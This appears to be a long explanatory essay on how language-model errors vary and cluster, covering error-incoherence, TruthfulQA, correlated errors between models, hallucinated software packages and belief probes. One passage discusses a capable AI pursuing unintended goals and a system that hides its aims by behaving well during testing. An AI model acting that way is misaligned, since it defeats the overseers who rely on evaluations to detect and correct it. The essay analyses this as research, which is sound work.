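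In long answers, an unstable error can lead to further errors that look stable. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabrication in a run of unsupported claims with the ones that directly followed it. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on the later fabrications, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Model A's centenary of 2007 is like these later fabrications, since it follows almost automatically once the model has written 1907. A detector that looks for disagreement is therefore most likely to catch an error at the start of such a run.

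Repeated failure is also only limited evidence that a model is making the same error each time. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) compares three attempts each by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5 at fixing reported software problems. Gemini's results varied least from run to run. But a model that fails all three attempts may have written three different faulty fixes. The risk ratio in *MortarBench* has the same limitation, because it counts any wrong second answer, whether or not it matches the first.

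### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, whether or not they are right. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know how much of a model's error comes from that variation. They use a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer, and variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually take the average over many models from different training runs, but Hägele and colleagues take it over many runs of one trained model. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same errors on every run, to 1, where its average answer is right and all of the error is scatter.

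For multiple-choice questions, one way to put numbers on this is the Brier score. Write each answer as a list with one entry per option, 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the rest. If y is the list for the right answer, f the list for a single run and f̂ the average of f over all runs, then

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̂‖² + E‖f̂ − f‖²

where E means the average over runs and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The left side is the error, and the terms on the right are bias² and variance.

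If A is right and the model chooses evenly among B, C and D, the average answer is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Bias² is 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 4/3. Each answer differs from the average by 2/3 on the chosen option and by 1/3 on each of the other two wrong options, so the variance is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. The error is 2, and error-incoherence is 1/3. The table compares this with other ways of answering.

| Behaviour over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
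|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses evenly among the three wrong options | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Chooses evenly among all four options | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Is right 60% of the time and otherwise always chooses the same wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A model that chooses evenly among the three wrong options looks erratic when the question is repeated. But it never chooses the correct answer, A, which a random guesser would choose a quarter of the time. This consistent tendency away from A appears in the figures as bias.

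The last row has the same proportions as the sotorasib example. Its error-incoherence is the highest in the table even though all its wrong answers are identical, because switching between a right answer and a wrong one counts as variance. When each run gives one answer to a four-option question, this version of the measure can exceed 1/2 only if the model is right more than a quarter of the time. A high value therefore means that the model often gets the question right on another attempt, but its wrong answers may all be the same.

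For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a different version of the decomposition, based on the logarithms of probabilities. They asked the leading models to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. They report the same overall trends with the Brier version and when the models choose a single option.

### Reasoning length, size and difficulty

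Hägele and colleagues tested three of the leading models of mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs checked by automatic tests (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and sampled each three times, so the variance on those two benchmarks reflects changes in the prompt as well as the random seed.

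Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. The clearest finding, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions with longer average reasoning. It was also higher for software repairs that took more actions.

Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, which could explain the result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although average accuracy was similar in both groups. But telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged, as the theory predicts.

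The results on model size are less clear. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not. Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for a function's lowest point. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

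Shen and Yao (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*. They sampled 20 answers per question and examined the questions where the most frequent answer was wrong. The wrong answers were concentrated on one option more than an even choice would produce, and on many questions they were all the same. The concentration was greater in larger models and in reasoning models. Part of this comes from how the questions were selected, since the most frequent answer is more likely to be wrong when one wrong answer is popular.

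The two findings are compatible, because Shen and Yao measured only how the wrong answers were distributed, while error-incoherence also counts switches between right and wrong answers. A model that alternates between the right answer and one recurring wrong answer will score high on both measures.

A model sometimes repeats the same wrong answer after reasoning. Shen and Yao had Qwen3-8B answer questions immediately and then again after reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 26 percent of the initially wrong answers stayed the same. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, 62 percent did.

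### From benchmark errors to future failures

Hägele and colleagues study error-incoherence because of a long-standing worry that a very capable AI might pursue a goal its developers never intended. Such an AI would fail consistently in one direction, which they equate with bias. They conclude from their results that failures on long, difficult tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

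They give two reasons to expect this besides the measurements. First, training a system to pursue any single goal reliably is difficult, so it shouldn't happen by accident. Second, small variations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging many attempts would help, but an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

The evidence on how variation builds up within a run is mixed. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) examined 23 combinations of model and problem set. In nine, signs of uncertainty predicted failure steadily better up to the end of the reasoning, as expected if variation accumulates gradually. In the other 14, signs from the early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than signs from the whole, as if the model had gone wrong early and continued from there. Most of those 14 differences were not statistically significant.

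The paper drew sharp criticism on the forum LessWrong. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects first to the word "incoherence", which the original version used without "error". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent's actions don't fit together, but in the paper the word refers only to a ratio. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would therefore count as highly incoherent even though it almost never failed, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

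A member of the research team, replying under RobertM's post, agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team revised the blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". The team member also acknowledged that the measure doesn't cover whether errors within a single run agree with one another. The follow-on fabrications that Chakrabarti studied, for example, could agree within each run and still differ between runs.

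RobertM also argues that the results on size tend to go against the paper's emphasis, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. In another reply, the team points to a positive relationship in two of three settings. But one of those is the experiment with very small networks, and the other is a survey in which 15 people supplied or ranked examples of machines, animals, people and institutions. Neither tests large language models. For those, the team summarizes the relationship better in its revised blog post, where a heading describes it as "inconsistent".

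The result on reasoning length has held up better, but its interpretation is unsettled. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options seem plausible than a short one can. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more whichever model gave them, and the result would reflect the questions instead of the models. The within-question comparison can't rule this out. The correlation would still help someone decide which answers to check, but it would be weaker evidence about what more capable models will be like.

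Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes three causes of the variance: a model may lose track of information it received earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its values wrongly. The post predicts that lost information accounts for most of the variance in long tasks, and suggests repeating that information just before the model acts to see whether the error disappears. The proposal is plausible but untested.

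The deepest disagreement is about extrapolation. RobertM sees almost no evidence about superintelligent systems in experiments on tiny networks and exam questions. The team replies that trends measured in small models have often continued in large ones, and that such measurements are a better guide than thought experiments. That is a fair defence of measuring trends, but it doesn't address systems that hide their aims. The team says such a system would show up as bias because it would consistently steer towards an outcome nobody wanted. But this bias would appear only once the system acted on its aims, so a system that behaved well throughout testing would not increase the measured bias.

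Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for models trained towards a badly specified goal. They believe their own tasks rewarded roughly the right thing, and they expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers train them towards the wrong one. The results are decent evidence that errors on long tasks vary from run to run, but weak evidence about which dangers a much more capable system would pose.

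### Spread that follows a rule

Neither measure can show whether the spread of wrong answers follows a rule. Model A gave ten different years for the Harrow Fen library, so its semantic entropy is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, but all ten years fall between 1903 and 1912. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the meanings are, so it would have been the same if the years had ranged from 1650 to 2020.

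Error-incoherence depends on how the tester represents the answers. If each year counts as a separate option, Model A's ten answers score 0.45 and look highly erratic. If the years count as numbers, the average answer is 1907.5, which is 26.5 years too early. Bias² is then about 702 and the variance is only 8.25, so error-incoherence is about 0.01 and the same answers look almost perfectly consistent.

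Even the second calculation shows only that Model A's dates for this one library are too early. To find out whether the model puts every village library in the same decade, the tester has to ask about other villages, because taking more samples or rewording the question would only produce more dates for this library.

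## Patterns in wrong answers: topic, frequency and agreement between models

Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors don't cluster by topic, so comparing a model's answers to many questions should reveal little pattern. They write that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

Even Schneier and Sanders don't treat the errors as pure noise, because they describe several regularities. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, though pollsters see the same thing in people. Models favor words that were common in their training text, so they may produce "America" when the right answer is somewhere more exotic. Some also retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle.

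Taken literally, though, the claim makes testable predictions. Error rates should be similar across subjects. A mistake on one question should not predict a mistake on the next question about the same subject. Absurd mistakes should be about as common as plausible ones.

### Errors at the edge of the training text

Error rates vary by subject, and models, like people, make more errors where they know less. For example, models sometimes recommend software packages (ready-made code that programmers install) that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) found that all 16 models tested on Python did this more often when a request concerned something that had become popular within the past year, at a rate about 10 percent higher on average. The models' training text had said little or nothing about these newer topics. Models also miss rare facts more often than common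 ones, because a fact that appears only once or twice in the training text is hard to learn.

People's errors also cluster by what each person hasn't learned. Someone who never studied calculus will miss many calculus questions, while someone else will miss the law questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for the same pattern in models, reasoning that answers to questions that depend on the same knowledge should be right or wrong together. In repeated runs of a single model, Ali found no such grouping as long as every answer was drawn independently. This result was almost guaranteed, because with fixed weights and a separate random draw for each question, an error on one question can't affect another, even if the model is much worse at calculus than at history.

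The comparison across 24 models is more informative. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options. The remaining pattern was barely detectable, and Ali traced it to Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of nearly identical models. This gives Schneier and Sanders some support, since the models don't seem to have individual weak subjects as people do. But the test compares models with one another, so it would miss a subject that is hard for all of them.

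### Popular misconceptions

Errors can follow a pattern in what the wrong answer is, as well as in when it occurs. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, reasoned that a model trained to match web text will learn popular falsehoods along with facts. They wrote 817 questions to elicit these falsehoods, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They call a false answer "imitative" if the training text makes it likely. Other false answers come from a failure to learn, as when GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643.

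The best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers 58 percent of the time. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94 percent of a sample of the questions. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. For example, when the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

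The 58 percent comes from questions selected to be hard for GPT-3, so it is not an error rate for ordinary questions. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right. That left 437, and they used what they had learned to write 380 more. Selecting questions this way can also pick up ones that confuse a model for other reasons, such as odd phrasing. To check for this, they asked questions with the same phrasing but no misconception behind them, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The misconceptions therefore seem to explain why larger models did worse on the original questions.

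Most of these models had only been pretrained. Lin and colleagues expected training for something other than imitation to help more than increasing model size, and models released soon afterwards did score higher, though still well below the person. Newer models still make errors on the benchmark. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave it to 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, and had each model answer every question five times. For every pair of models, there were at least 30 questions that one or the other got wrong at least once. A single wrong answer was enough to count a question, and the result doesn't show that the wrong answers were still the popular ones.

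### Improbable right answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) also started from how models are trained. They argued that a system built to predict the next word would do better when the right answer is likely text, even in mechanical tasks, where the answer's likelihood should not matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

One task was to decode a cipher by moving every letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51 percent of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to write a list of words in reverse order, it was right 97 percent of the time for likely outputs and 53 percent for unlikely ones. The likelihood of the input affected accuracy less than the likelihood of the output did.

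Models' accuracy also depends on how common the task is. Ciphers that shift letters by 13 places are over 100 times more common on the web than ciphers that shift them by 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." when it was 12. GPT-4 could also multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

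McCoy and colleagues stated their rule before they ran the tests. It predicts when errors will occur and partly predicts their content, since the wrong answer tends to be more ordinary than the right one. For instance, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered "30" when there were 29, and "30" appears in print more often than "29". The rule doesn't predict which ordinary sentence will replace the right one.

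A year later the same team tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 92 percent for the most likely messages to 47 percent for the least likely. How common a task was no longer had much effect on accuracy, but the effect returned when the team made the tasks harder, for example by having the model sort words that all began with the letter "i". Task frequency also affected the amount of reasoning. The model scored almost 100 percent on acronyms made from either the first or the second letter of each word, but it used far more tokens for the rarer, second-letter kind.

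McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model may be biased toward likely text whenever it writes, including in its hidden reasoning, or it may be more likely to follow lines of reasoning that lead to a likely-looking answer. Today's models are much stronger than o1-preview, so a current test would probably need harder tasks to detect the effect.

### Plausible mistakes

At least in older models, reasoning errors lean towards conclusions that people find believable, so sensible mistakes are more likely than absurd ones. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked models and people whether arguments were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose that all students read and that some people who read also write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays,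 because the essay writers might all be non-students. Many people accept the argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept it if "write essays" becomes "are professors", although the logic is the same.

Lampinen and colleagues tested five language models and human participants on logical arguments written for the study, so the models could not have been repeating answers to published ones. All five models and the human participants were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid whenever its conclusion was believable. Models and people also tended to do worse on the same arguments.

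The size of the effect depended on how hard the task was. Lampinen and colleagues found no detectable effect on accuracy in one-step inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. The hardest task was the Wason selection task, in which the participant chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. People and three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, while the other two models showed only a marginally significant advantage. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that later studies found the same bias in multiple-choice arguments and in other kinds of logical inference.

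A model with this bias will rarely reach an absurd conclusion, such as that cabbages eat goats. Its mistakes are more likely to be ones that a reader would also make and therefore overlook. These should worry users more than absurd errors, which are easy to see.

Wrong facts tend to be plausible in a similar way. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an irrelevant sentence before a factual question to see how the answer changed. In one example, the base model Llama-3 8B completed a sentence about the original language of a work called *A Secret* with "French". When the prompt first said that Honda makes the Honda Civic, the model answered "Japanese" instead. That answer is wrong, but it is still a language, and it fits Honda's home country.

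The researchers examined 500 answers that entered a model's top three candidates only after the irrelevant sentence was added. Of these, 84.4 percent were the right kind of thing, such as a language or a place, 81.6 percent reflected some feature of the irrelevant sentence, and 71.0 percent did both. The first figure is more informative than the second. The answers were chosen because the added sentence had promoted them, so it is not surprising that many reflected it, but nothing in the selection required them to be of the right kind.

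Adding the sentence changed 38.3 percent of Llama-3's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2 to 43.1 percent, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the effect. Many of these errors are therefore both unstable and patterned, like Model A's library dates.

Cheng and colleagues also examined the models' internal computations. The models first represented a general class, such as languages, and selected a particular member only in later layers. Information from the question and from the irrelevant sentence passed through separate pathways. When the researchers disabled key parts of the irrelevant sentence's pathway, the answer could change from "Japanese" back to "French". This is better evidence of how the models produce an answer than a pattern in the answers can be, but it comes from base models without post-training.

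### Packages that don't exist

If a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. The attack works only if the same invented name comes up again, so researchers have measured how often it does.

Spracklen and colleagues used language models to generate 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7 percent of them didn't exist. They then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent, so an average repetition rate would have been misleading.

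The invented package names followed few simple rules. Nearly half differed from the closest real name by six or more characters, so most were not spelling mistakes. Only 0.17 percent were names of deleted packages. Matches with another programming language were more common, and 8.7 percent of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript packages.

Newer models invent packages less often. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the study on recent models and found rates between 3.6 and 5.0 percent. It also found that every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the pattern in the original study. A rule that predicts the errors of one generation of models may therefore fail for the next.

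Invented names still recur. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied invented "skills", add-ons for AI agents. The researchers ran 500 prompts ten times each and recorded the invented name that a model gave most often for each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, and in all ten runs in 53 percent of cases. Some of the names belonged to real packages or tools that the model had presented as skills.

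### When different models give the same wrong answer

If errors were random, two models that both missed a question would agree on the wrong answer only by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published results from two leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen evenly among the three wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, which covered 349 models and where most questions had ten options, pairs of models agreed on 42 percent of shared errors, compared with 13 percent by chance.

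Models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues allowed for these similarities. This makes models poor judges of other models. A judge will mark a mistake as correct if it shares that mistake, so judges overrate models weaker than themselves.

Voting among models is less useful when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but 15 models guessing blindly among four options would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time. The 98.4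 percent figure therefore doesn't by itself support the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

Agreement is not limited to multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If N estimates have errors with correlation r, averaging them is only as good as averaging

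N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent estimates. With N at 30 and r at 0.59, that is about 1.65, so asking thirty models is worth less than asking two independent ones.

Open-ended inventions overlap much less between models. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 percent of the distinct invented package names each came from just one model, even though several of the models belonged to the same families. The overlap is smaller partly because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, while a package can have almost any name. Still, a conference abstract for an early version of the 2026 replication, on the OpenSSF (2026) event site, reports 127 names that all five of its models produced, though the study has since revised its error rates.

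### Shared errors that come from the questions

The one-third figure holds only if models are equally likely to pick each wrong option, but test writers deliberately include tempting ones. Agreement above one third therefore doesn't prove that models have the same false beliefs, or even that they are similar. The table shows how often two models would agree when both are wrong if all they shared was a tendency to pick some wrong options more often than others.

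| How each model's errors divide among the three wrong options | Agreement between two independent models |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 46% |
| 75%, 15%, 10% | 60% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 82% |

The third row reproduces the average on the Helm leaderboard.

At least some of the errors a model repeats may come from the wording of the answer options rather than from a false belief about the topic. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) took nine questions about short passages, removed the passages and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. When he also removed the questions and told the model to pick one of the answers, it still strongly favored certain answers, sometimes the same ones as before.

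The answer key can also be wrong. Bradley compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that every pair agreed on wrong answers more often than uniform random guessing would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct, so when almost every model agrees on an answer that differs from the key, it makes sense to check the key first.

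Faulty answer keys might also partly explain why accurate models agree more. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong. If a weak model has 400 answers marked wrong, few of them will be on those 30 questions. If a strong model has 60 marked wrong, half of them may be on those questions, and another strong model will give the same answers because both are right. Faulty keys are unlikely to fully explain agreement in general. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possible key errors, and removing them hardly changed the results.

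The program that counts errors can also add false agreement. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) searched Rust code for packages that don't exist. Of the packages the models referred to, it classed 22 percent as invented. Nearly half of these were names of real Rust components that the program took for packages. Different models shared 55 percent of such names, compared with 25 percent of the other inventions. But code can correctly refer to a component like "thread" if an earlier line imports it, and the search rules described in the paper would still flag it. Five of the ten most common names classed as invented, including "tu32" and "thashset", are real Rust names with a stray "t" in front, which a program would produce if it misread `\t`, the code for a tab. Some of the agreement between models may therefore be on correct code.

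*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which it compares with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. An unforeseeable event can itself make errors correlate, because every forecaster who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction. The figures for people come from other research, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

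### Correcting for tempting options

Tieman and Markou tried to remove the effect of tempting options. They tested their 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. For each pair of models, they compared every attempt by one with every attempt by the other and excluded the comparisons in which both were right. They then calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer in the remaining comparisons.

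To work out how much agreement to expect, they used the other 36 models. If those models nearly always fall for option C, then two more models choosing C is no surprise. Let p_i and p_j be the two models' overall error rates, and let h be the average chance that two wrong answers from the other models match. Then

expected = h · p_i p_j / (p_i + p_j − p_i p_j)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

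A κ of 0 means that the pair agreed as often as expected, and a κ of 1 means that their agreement exceeded the expected level by as much as possible. This correction can change the conclusion about a pair. In four examples from GPQA-Diamond, two pairs of models agreed more than expected on a question and two agreed less.

When the pairs of models were grouped by how similarly they write, the average κ for each group was between about 0.09 and 0.17. A mixture of easy and hard questions can inflate κ, as it can the ratio in *MortarBench*, because the formula uses each model's overall error rate. Suppose two unrelated models always get the same half of the questions right and guess blindly among four options on the other half. Each has an error rate of 0.375, and h is 1/3, so the expected agreement is 0.077. The actual agreement is 0.2, because all the errors fall on the same hard questions.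 That gives a κ of 0.13, in the middle of the range that Tieman and Markou report, even though the models' wrong answers are independent guesses.

The correction also removes agreement that comes from training text common to all the models. If all 38 models learned the same misconception from the same websites, two models' agreement on it would count as expected, because the other 36 would share it. The corrected figure therefore shows whether two models resemble each other more than they resemble models in general. It can't show whether models in general make the same mistakes because of the questions or because of their training text.

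Differences between pairs of models are better evidence about the models themselves, because all the pairs answered the same questions. Tieman and Markou measured how similarly two models write by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, since texts with more in common compress better together. On all ten benchmarks, models that wrote more similarly tended to share more wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 between difference in writing and shared failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues similarly found that models from the same company agree more. In the study of numerical estimates, however, models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than other models.

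A different correction is needed when models favour certain positions in a list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and allowed for how often each model's wrong answers fell on each letter. In one comparison, both models missed only 12 of the same questions, and their agreement beyond what the letter frequencies would produce was not statistically significant. The models still gave their shared wrong answers confidently, usually repeating them when asked again, so neither asking again nor consulting the second model would have exposed the errors.

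### What a pattern reveals about its cause

These results contradict the idea that models' errors are random, but the errors can look random because users can't tell from the tasks themselves which ones a model will get wrong more often. A person who can decode a cipher with a shift of 13 can also decode one with a shift of 12, and a person who can count 30 letters can count 29. A model's accuracy differs between such tasks because some kinds of text appear more often on the web than others, which most users have no reason to think about. Schneier and Sanders are therefore right that habits for catching human mistakes may not catch these errors.

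A pattern in the answers usually fits several explanations. The largest GPT-3 might have said that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because it was completing a familiar saying, or because it had learned the superstition as a fact. Models and people both prefer believable conclusions, but they may reach them in different ways. If a model invents the same package in ten out of ten responses to a prompt, that package has a high probability after the prompt, but the model could do this without representing the package as real.

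Some of the results narrow the possible explanations. McCoy and colleagues predicted the effect of improbable answers from the way models learn and found it where they expected, so it is probably connected to next-word prediction. Cheng and colleagues went further by changing the network and showing that the answer changed. To test whether the largest GPT-3 is repeating a saying or applying the superstition behind it, a tester could ask it other questions, such as whether someone who has just broken a mirror should put off a risky investment.

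## Whether false answers fit with the rest of what a model accepts

The question about a broken mirror and a risky investment tests integration because it shows whether the model applies the superstition outside the saying. One such question isn't enough, since a false answer can fit with some of the model's other answers and conflict with the rest.

### Four tests of integration

A model with an integrated error repeats it when the question is reworded, accepts its consequences, uses it in other tasks, and keeps it when challenged. For example, a tester could ask questions to check for each of these behaviors in Model C, which dates the Harrow Fen library to 1921 instead of 1934.

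| Test | Example | Reply that fits 1921 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | In what year could villagers first borrow books from a public library? | 1921 |
| Consequences | When is the library's centenary? | 2021 |
| Use in other tasks | Write a timeline of the village between the wars | The opening appears under 1921 |
| Challenge | Are you sure? Another source gives 1934 | The model keeps to 1921 |

Model C has already passed the tests of consequences and use, but nobody has reworded the question or challenged its answer.

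All four tests need a comparison. A model might answer that Harrow Fen had a library in 1930 based on a general assumption that most villages had one, without using the 1921 date. Asking the same question of a model that doesn't make the error would help rule this out. Abandoning a false answer when challenged is weak evidence against integration if the model abandons correct answers just as readily. Some errors also have few consequences to test. A wrong birthday for a stranger implies a wrong star sign and perhaps a wrong age, but not much else.

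### Error against a background of truth

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a general reason to think that a speaker can hold false beliefs only alongside true ones. He argued that an interpreter has to start by assuming that most of what a speaker believes is true, because otherwise the interpreter couldn't make sense of the speaker's beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates this principle of charity with a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter begins with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, rather than with the speaker's views on monetary policy. Once these obvious matters connect the speaker's words to the world, the speaker can have many false beliefs about other things.

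A model can likewise be wrong about when the library opened only if its answer is about the library. That is plausible if the model also says that libraries lend books and that 1921 came before 1934. If it called the library a river and 1921 a colour, "the library opened in 1921" would not express a false belief about the library, because nothing would connect the sentence to the library. Davidson also held that beliefs must form a largely coherent system, and that an isolated "belief" that fits with nothing else isn't really a belief. By this standard, Model B's answer of 1921 is a poor candidate for a belief, because the date the model gives for the fiftieth anniversary doesn't follow from that answer.

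It is unclear how far Davidson's argument applies to language models. A network that has learned to match what people write will produce mostly true and mostly coherent sentences whether or not it has any beliefs. Having the background of truth that Davidson requires may therefore not be enough to show that a model has beliefs. The training text also comes from many writers who disagree with one another, so the background need not amount to a single point of view.

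Interpreters of people can use actions as well as words. For example, they can offer someone a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, and see which bet the person takes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't collect its winnings and has no obvious use for money. They add that models do no long-term planning. That was a fair description in 2024, but models now carry out long tasks with tools, so there is more behaviour to interpret, although most of it is still text.

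### Conditions on an internal state

Because behaviour is limited but the inside of the network is open to inspection, Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a sentence) and predicts whether the network represents the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling what the probe finds a belief, all of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

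- Accuracy: on matters where the model should know the answer, the state mostly marks true sentences as true.
- Coherence: the state respects logic and ignores wording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works for cities, numbers and any other subject.
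- Use: the model relies on the state in deciding what to write. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If a researcher alters the state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, the recommendation should get worse.

No single condition is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that other researchers had selected for accuracy alone. It scored over 80 percent on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated sentences, so it had probably found something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. A tester can check coherence without knowing the truth. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a coherent probe should mark exactly one of those claims as true. But a coherent probe may also track something other than truth, because "most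 Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent a property as "this is true".

The accuracy condition leaves room for false beliefs because Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a starting point, much as Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences about the weather. A researcher first finds a state that tracks the truth where the truth is well known, and can then look for falsehoods that the same state marks as true, which should include integrated errors.

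Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four requirements for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly on practical grounds, since researchers couldn't work with a state they had to locate again for each subject. They also report weak evidence that models don't meet it, because the internal direction that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. A model that represented truth differently from subject to subject could act on a false answer everywhere, and the probe could still fail to detect that the model accepts it.

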